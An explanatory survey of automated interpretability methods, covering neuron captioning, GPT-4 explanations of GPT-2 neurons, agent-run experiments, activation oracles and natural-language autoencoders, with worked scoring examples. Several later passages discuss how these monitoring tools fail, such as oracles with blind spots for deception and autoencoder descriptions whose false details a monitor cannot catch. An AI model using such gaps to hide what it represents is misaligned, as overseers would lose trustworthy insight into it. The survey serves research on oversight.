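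Even when a measure of interpretability is consistent, its results can depend on what it counts. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues ranked ResNet above GoogLeNet, but GoogLeNet later came first among 835 models on Zimmermann and colleagues' score. Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts detected in a layer, and found that tripling the number of channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer produced many more detectors. A wide layer can therefore score well on their count even if a typical channel is hard to interpret.

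### Writing a caption for a neuron

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a captioning program that doesn't need a fixed list of labels. It takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, with the active regions marked, and writes a phrase describing what they have in common. To train it, the researchers collected 60,000 descriptions from people, three for each of about 20,000 neurons in seven vision networks.

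An ordinary captioning model tends to choose safe, general phrases, so MILAN favours descriptions that are likely for these images but unusual for neurons in general:

score of description d = log p(d | images) − 0.2 × log p(d)

Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.30 for the images and 0.20 for neurons in general, while "floppy ears" has probabilities of 0.12 and 0.001. An ordinary captioning model would choose "animals". With natural logarithms, MILAN's scores are −0.88 for "animals" and −0.74 for "floppy ears", so it chooses the more specific description.

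The researchers compared MILAN's descriptions with human ones using BERTScore, an automated measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. On four networks not used to train it, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for *Network Dissection*. A version trained only on convolutional networks scored 0.34 on a vision transformer, about as well as versions trained on one convolutional design and tested on another. MILAN can transfer across architectures because it takes only images as input, not the network's internal values.

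These scores depend on the human descriptions, which later work found too noisy for such comparisons. MILAN also made mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes and leaving cupcakes out of its description of a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes. *CoSy* (2024) adds that MILAN's need for a specially labelled dataset limits its use on other tasks.

The researchers got more convincing results when they used the descriptions to change an image classifier. Text in the images was misleadingly associated with some labels, so they searched for neurons that responded to text and deleted them. The classifier then did better on test images where the text pointed to the wrong label.

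### Predicting activations from an explanation

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4, then its most capable language model, to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes, describes the procedure. The researchers ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and selected the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. From these passages' tokens and activations, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text provided without activations.

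The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Suppose the explanation is "names of cities" and the text is "flew to Paris in June":

| Token | Actual activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| flew | 0 | 0 |
| to | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 10 | 10 |
| in | 0 | 0 |
| June | 5 | 0 |

The actual activations average 3 and the predictions average 2. For each token, the computer multiplies the activation's difference from its average by the prediction's difference from its average, and these products add up to 70. The squared differences add up to 80 for the activations and 80 for the predictions, so the computer divides 70 by √(80 × 80) = 80. The score is 0.875, although the explanation misses June completely. Predicting 1 for Paris instead of 10 would give the same score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Real scores use many more tokens.

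On each of three published counts, fewer than 2% of the neurons had a high-scoring explanation. OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3% of the total, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* counts about 1,700, or 0.6%. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons*, a post on LessWrong, gives 5,203, or 1.7%, at a lower threshold of 0.7. OpenAI also reports that most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting, that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, and that the technique worked less well on larger models.

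Using neurons as the units was probably part of the problem. OpenAI's researchers also searched for directions in activation space that GPT-4 could explain well. In one layer, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, on a mix of strongly activating and random passages. But the search adjusted each direction to raise its score, so some improvement was guaranteed.

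Correlation doesn't show whether an explanation captures the neuron's effect on the output. To test this, the researchers can replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and run GPT-2 XL again:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the average activation)

If the predicted activations change the output by 0.02 and the average activation changes it by 0.10, the ablation score is 0.8. OpenAI mostly used correlation instead, because it takes much less computing and the two scores tended to agree.

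### Good scores, wrong explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8. For each one, the researchers had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation, then put them in sentences. The neurons fired on only 64% of these. The researchers also collected text on which the neurons fired, and the explanations covered only half of it. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day.

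The simulation score can easily miss such errors because it was based on five strongly activating passages and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it, so the mistake almost never affects the score.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the neurons carried the information that their explanations described. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, setting it to its activation for the year 2000 should change the answer to 2001. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the predicted way.

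That result could occur even if the explanations were accurate, since many neurons may contribute to the same behaviour. The researchers therefore also changed groups of neurons. On every task except numbers, groups chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had no more effect than random groups. Groups chosen by how closely their activations tracked the concept had a far larger effect, which suggests that the layers did contain useful groups but the explanations were a poor way to find them.

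The researchers also criticise the wording of the explanations, more than 30% of which contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether pasta counts as related, so two people could test the same explanation and disagree about whether it passed.

### Better descriptions for less money

The cost of using models to describe features has fallen sharply since 2023. The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an openly available model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

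The quality of the descriptions has improved too. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their explainer model was given 10 to 20 strongly activating passages with the important words highlighted, and proposed 25 descriptions for each neuron, treating positive and negative activations separately. A small model trained as a simulator then scored every proposal on new text, and the researchers kept the best.

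Proposed explanations of the same neuron can score very differently. One neuron's candidates included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86.

On a random sample of 100 neurons, the chosen descriptions had an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by one of the researchers. The researcher could use the simulator to revise a description but tried only about three per neuron, so the machine's advantage may come partly from having more attempts. When Choi and colleagues used a different simulator that they had not trained for the task, the scores fell to 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the researcher. Because the score depends on the simulator, 0.61 doesn't mean that someone understands 61% of a neuron's behaviour.

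The saving in labour is much less debatable. The researcher took about 3.6 minutes per neuron, so describing just one sign of activation for every neuron would have taken about 27,500 hours. The program covered both signs for about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

### Agents that run their own experiments

The methods so far all work from examples that a program has already chosen, whereas an agent (a language model that can use tools and act on the results) can choose its own. To test this approach, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues wrote more than 2,000 small functions for *FIND* (2023) whose correct descriptions they knew. The functions covered arithmetic, text manipulation and facts, and some imitated polysemantic neurons by responding to two unrelated topics.

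One kind of function returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. The agent can't see this rule. It tries inputs such as Japan or Peru, looks at the outputs, and revises its hypothesis until it is ready to describe the function. The researchers then check whether the description matches the function's behaviour. If the agent writes code instead, they run the code on test inputs and compare its outputs with the function's.

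The best agent did better than methods that couldn't choose their own inputs, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Schwettmann and colleagues found that descriptions tended to capture a function's general behaviour but miss local exceptions. For example, if a function has an exception for South American countries, which are about 12 of the world's roughly 195, an agent that tries five countries at random has about a 73% chance of missing it.

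MAIA, a later agent from some of the same researchers, applies this approach to image networks. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it uses a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. The agent can look up the images that most activate a neuron, generate new ones, edit them, and record the results. It could test whether neuron 3b:379 detects clocks or curves without an analyst's help.

To score a description, a fresh copy of GPT-4 uses it to write seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. The descriptions by MAIA, MILAN and people together give 42 prompts. For each description, another copy of GPT-4 picks from all 42 the seven that should activate the neuron most and the seven that should activate it least. If the description is good, the neuron's actual activations should differ greatly between the two sets of images. On artificial neurons with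 known functions, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to those written by people.

Editing an image can show what causes a neuron to fire, which its top-activating examples alone can't. But it doesn't show how the neuron affects the network's output, and Atkinson and Feucht argue that both MAIA and OpenAI's method need more tests of this kind.

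### Models that read weights and activations

A more direct approach is to train one network to translate another network's weights into the program they implement. Lauro Langosco and others, and Thurnherr and Riesen, have done this for small transformers. The training requires many transformers whose programs are known, which researchers can make with a compiler that converts written programs into weights.

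Compiled weights are much tidier than weights produced by ordinary training, so success on them is weak evidence that the method would work on a real language model. The model reading the weights also has to recognise the same network in many forms. For example, five neurons can appear in 120 orders without changing what a layer computes.

Reading activations has been more practical for large models. Costarelli and colleagues trained a model to read another model's activations and answer questions in English about that model's behaviour. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this idea to a wide range of questions. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will study. The researchers insert the studied model's activations into the oracle's prompt in place of tokens, add a question, and train a small set of extra weights so that the oracle answers correctly.

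Researchers already know the answers to the training questions from the original text, such as what came before or after the passage, so no one has to label neurons by hand. The 2025 recipe used about a million examples and took 10 hours of computing on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights, or 90 hours on a newer chip for one with 70 billion. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used a later recipe on Qwen3.6-27B, with 4,500 training steps and activations supplied from every layer. Three quarters of the training data was split equally between questions about the user and questions about the text around a passage.

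The training method works across model families, but each oracle is still tied to one model. This is expected, because the same list of numbers can mean different things in two models' residual streams. The 2025 researchers trained a separate oracle for each of four models and used it only on that model or on versions of it with further training. The oracles worked on those versions without being retrained, which is useful for finding out what the further training changed.

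Oracles can also fail to report a concept that an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that some oracles given further training have blind spots for particular concepts. An answer that doesn't mention deception, for example, is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't representing it.

Users also cannot rely on an oracle to flag unreliable answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) cites a study in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. The paper also found that an oracle's verbally stated confidence gives almost no information about whether its answer is correct. Users can partly address this by asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that agree, though an oracle could make the same mistake every time.

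### Explanations that only have to rebuild an activation

Natural-language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them on three Claude models. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a written description. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards both copies for making

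reconstruction error = squared distance between h and the reconstructed activation

as small as possible. In principle, the description can mention concepts that the researchers never thought to ask about.

However, the training doesn't directly reward true statements. Suppose a model is reading about a doctor in Vienna. If the reconstructor produces the same activation from "a doctor in Prague", the false description gets the same reward as the true one. The descriptions contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and *From Correlation to Cause* reports that training doesn't make false claims less common.

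*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this weakness by having a monitor model compare the autoencoder's description of an activation with alternatives. The monitor chose the real description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one, two or four claims falsified, the monitor chose the real one only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A description can therefore identify an activation almost perfectly while leaving a reader unsure which of its details are true.

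In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that the usual training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but adds unsupported details. Chen proposes training the verbaliser to describe the whole range of activations that fit its text, instead of a single one. On models from three families, this method kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

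Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims and let the verbaliser use several layers and positions at once. They tested it on practical tasks, such as detecting undisclosed fabrications in a model's output. Every score improved early in training, but some later got worse, so an engineer who watched only the reconstruction error could train for too long.

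### The errors that automation inherits

A language model that replaces the analyst still works from the same evidence. BERT's neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each collection of text. A language model shown only the Quora questions that activated the neuron most would probably write "questions about the meaning of songs". A simulator tested on more Quora questions might give this explanation a high score, and the program could repeat the mistake for thousands of neurons in an afternoon.

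Most automated descriptions still start from the strongest activations. A tool on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts descriptions of neurons and features, shows a model 24 tokens around each activation peak, along with the ten output tokens the feature most promotes. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may not cover moderate activations, which sometimes matter more for the behaviour they want to explain. They also found neurons labelled "bible" that fired on text unrelated to the Bible.

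Automating the analysis makes some errors easier to fix. A program can sample passages from several collections and from the whole range of activations, which would be tedious for a person. It can also test words that fit an explanation but never appeared in the examples. But automation can introduce errors that a human analyst wouldn't make. A simulator and an explainer trained together may come to rely on patterns in the wording that people can't see, so that a description scores well without being any clearer to a reader.

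### Where people remain

By 2026, models can propose descriptions for every neuron, design experiments and answer questions about activations, but people still choose which questions are worth asking. An oracle answers the question in its prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues' agents had to judge hypotheses from an earlier search. An autoencoder doesn't need a question, but someone has to decide which of its many descriptions to follow up.

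People also decide what makes an explanation good. A description of a neuron as "days of the week" can pass a correlation test but fail a test of whether the neuron fires on "Thursday". Which result matters depends on the purpose. Someone browsing for ideas may accept a few false alarms, while an engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour needs to know where else the neuron fires. Choi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after trying their descriptions in practice, and recommend a score that penalises overly broad descriptions.

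Checking the model that does the evaluation is probably the hardest part to hand over. In MAIA's evaluation, copies of GPT-4 wrote the test prompts and chose between them, so a blind spot in GPT-4 could affect both steps. Known functions, like those in *FIND*, and human judges help to expose such problems, but many descriptions are not checked at all. For example, a small GPT model, at a bot's request, labelled one Llama-3.1-8B feature on Neuronpedia "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history", and the page lists no scores for that label.

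A person could check a random sample of Transluce's descriptions to estimate how reliable they generally are, but this would not show which of the unchecked ones are wrong.
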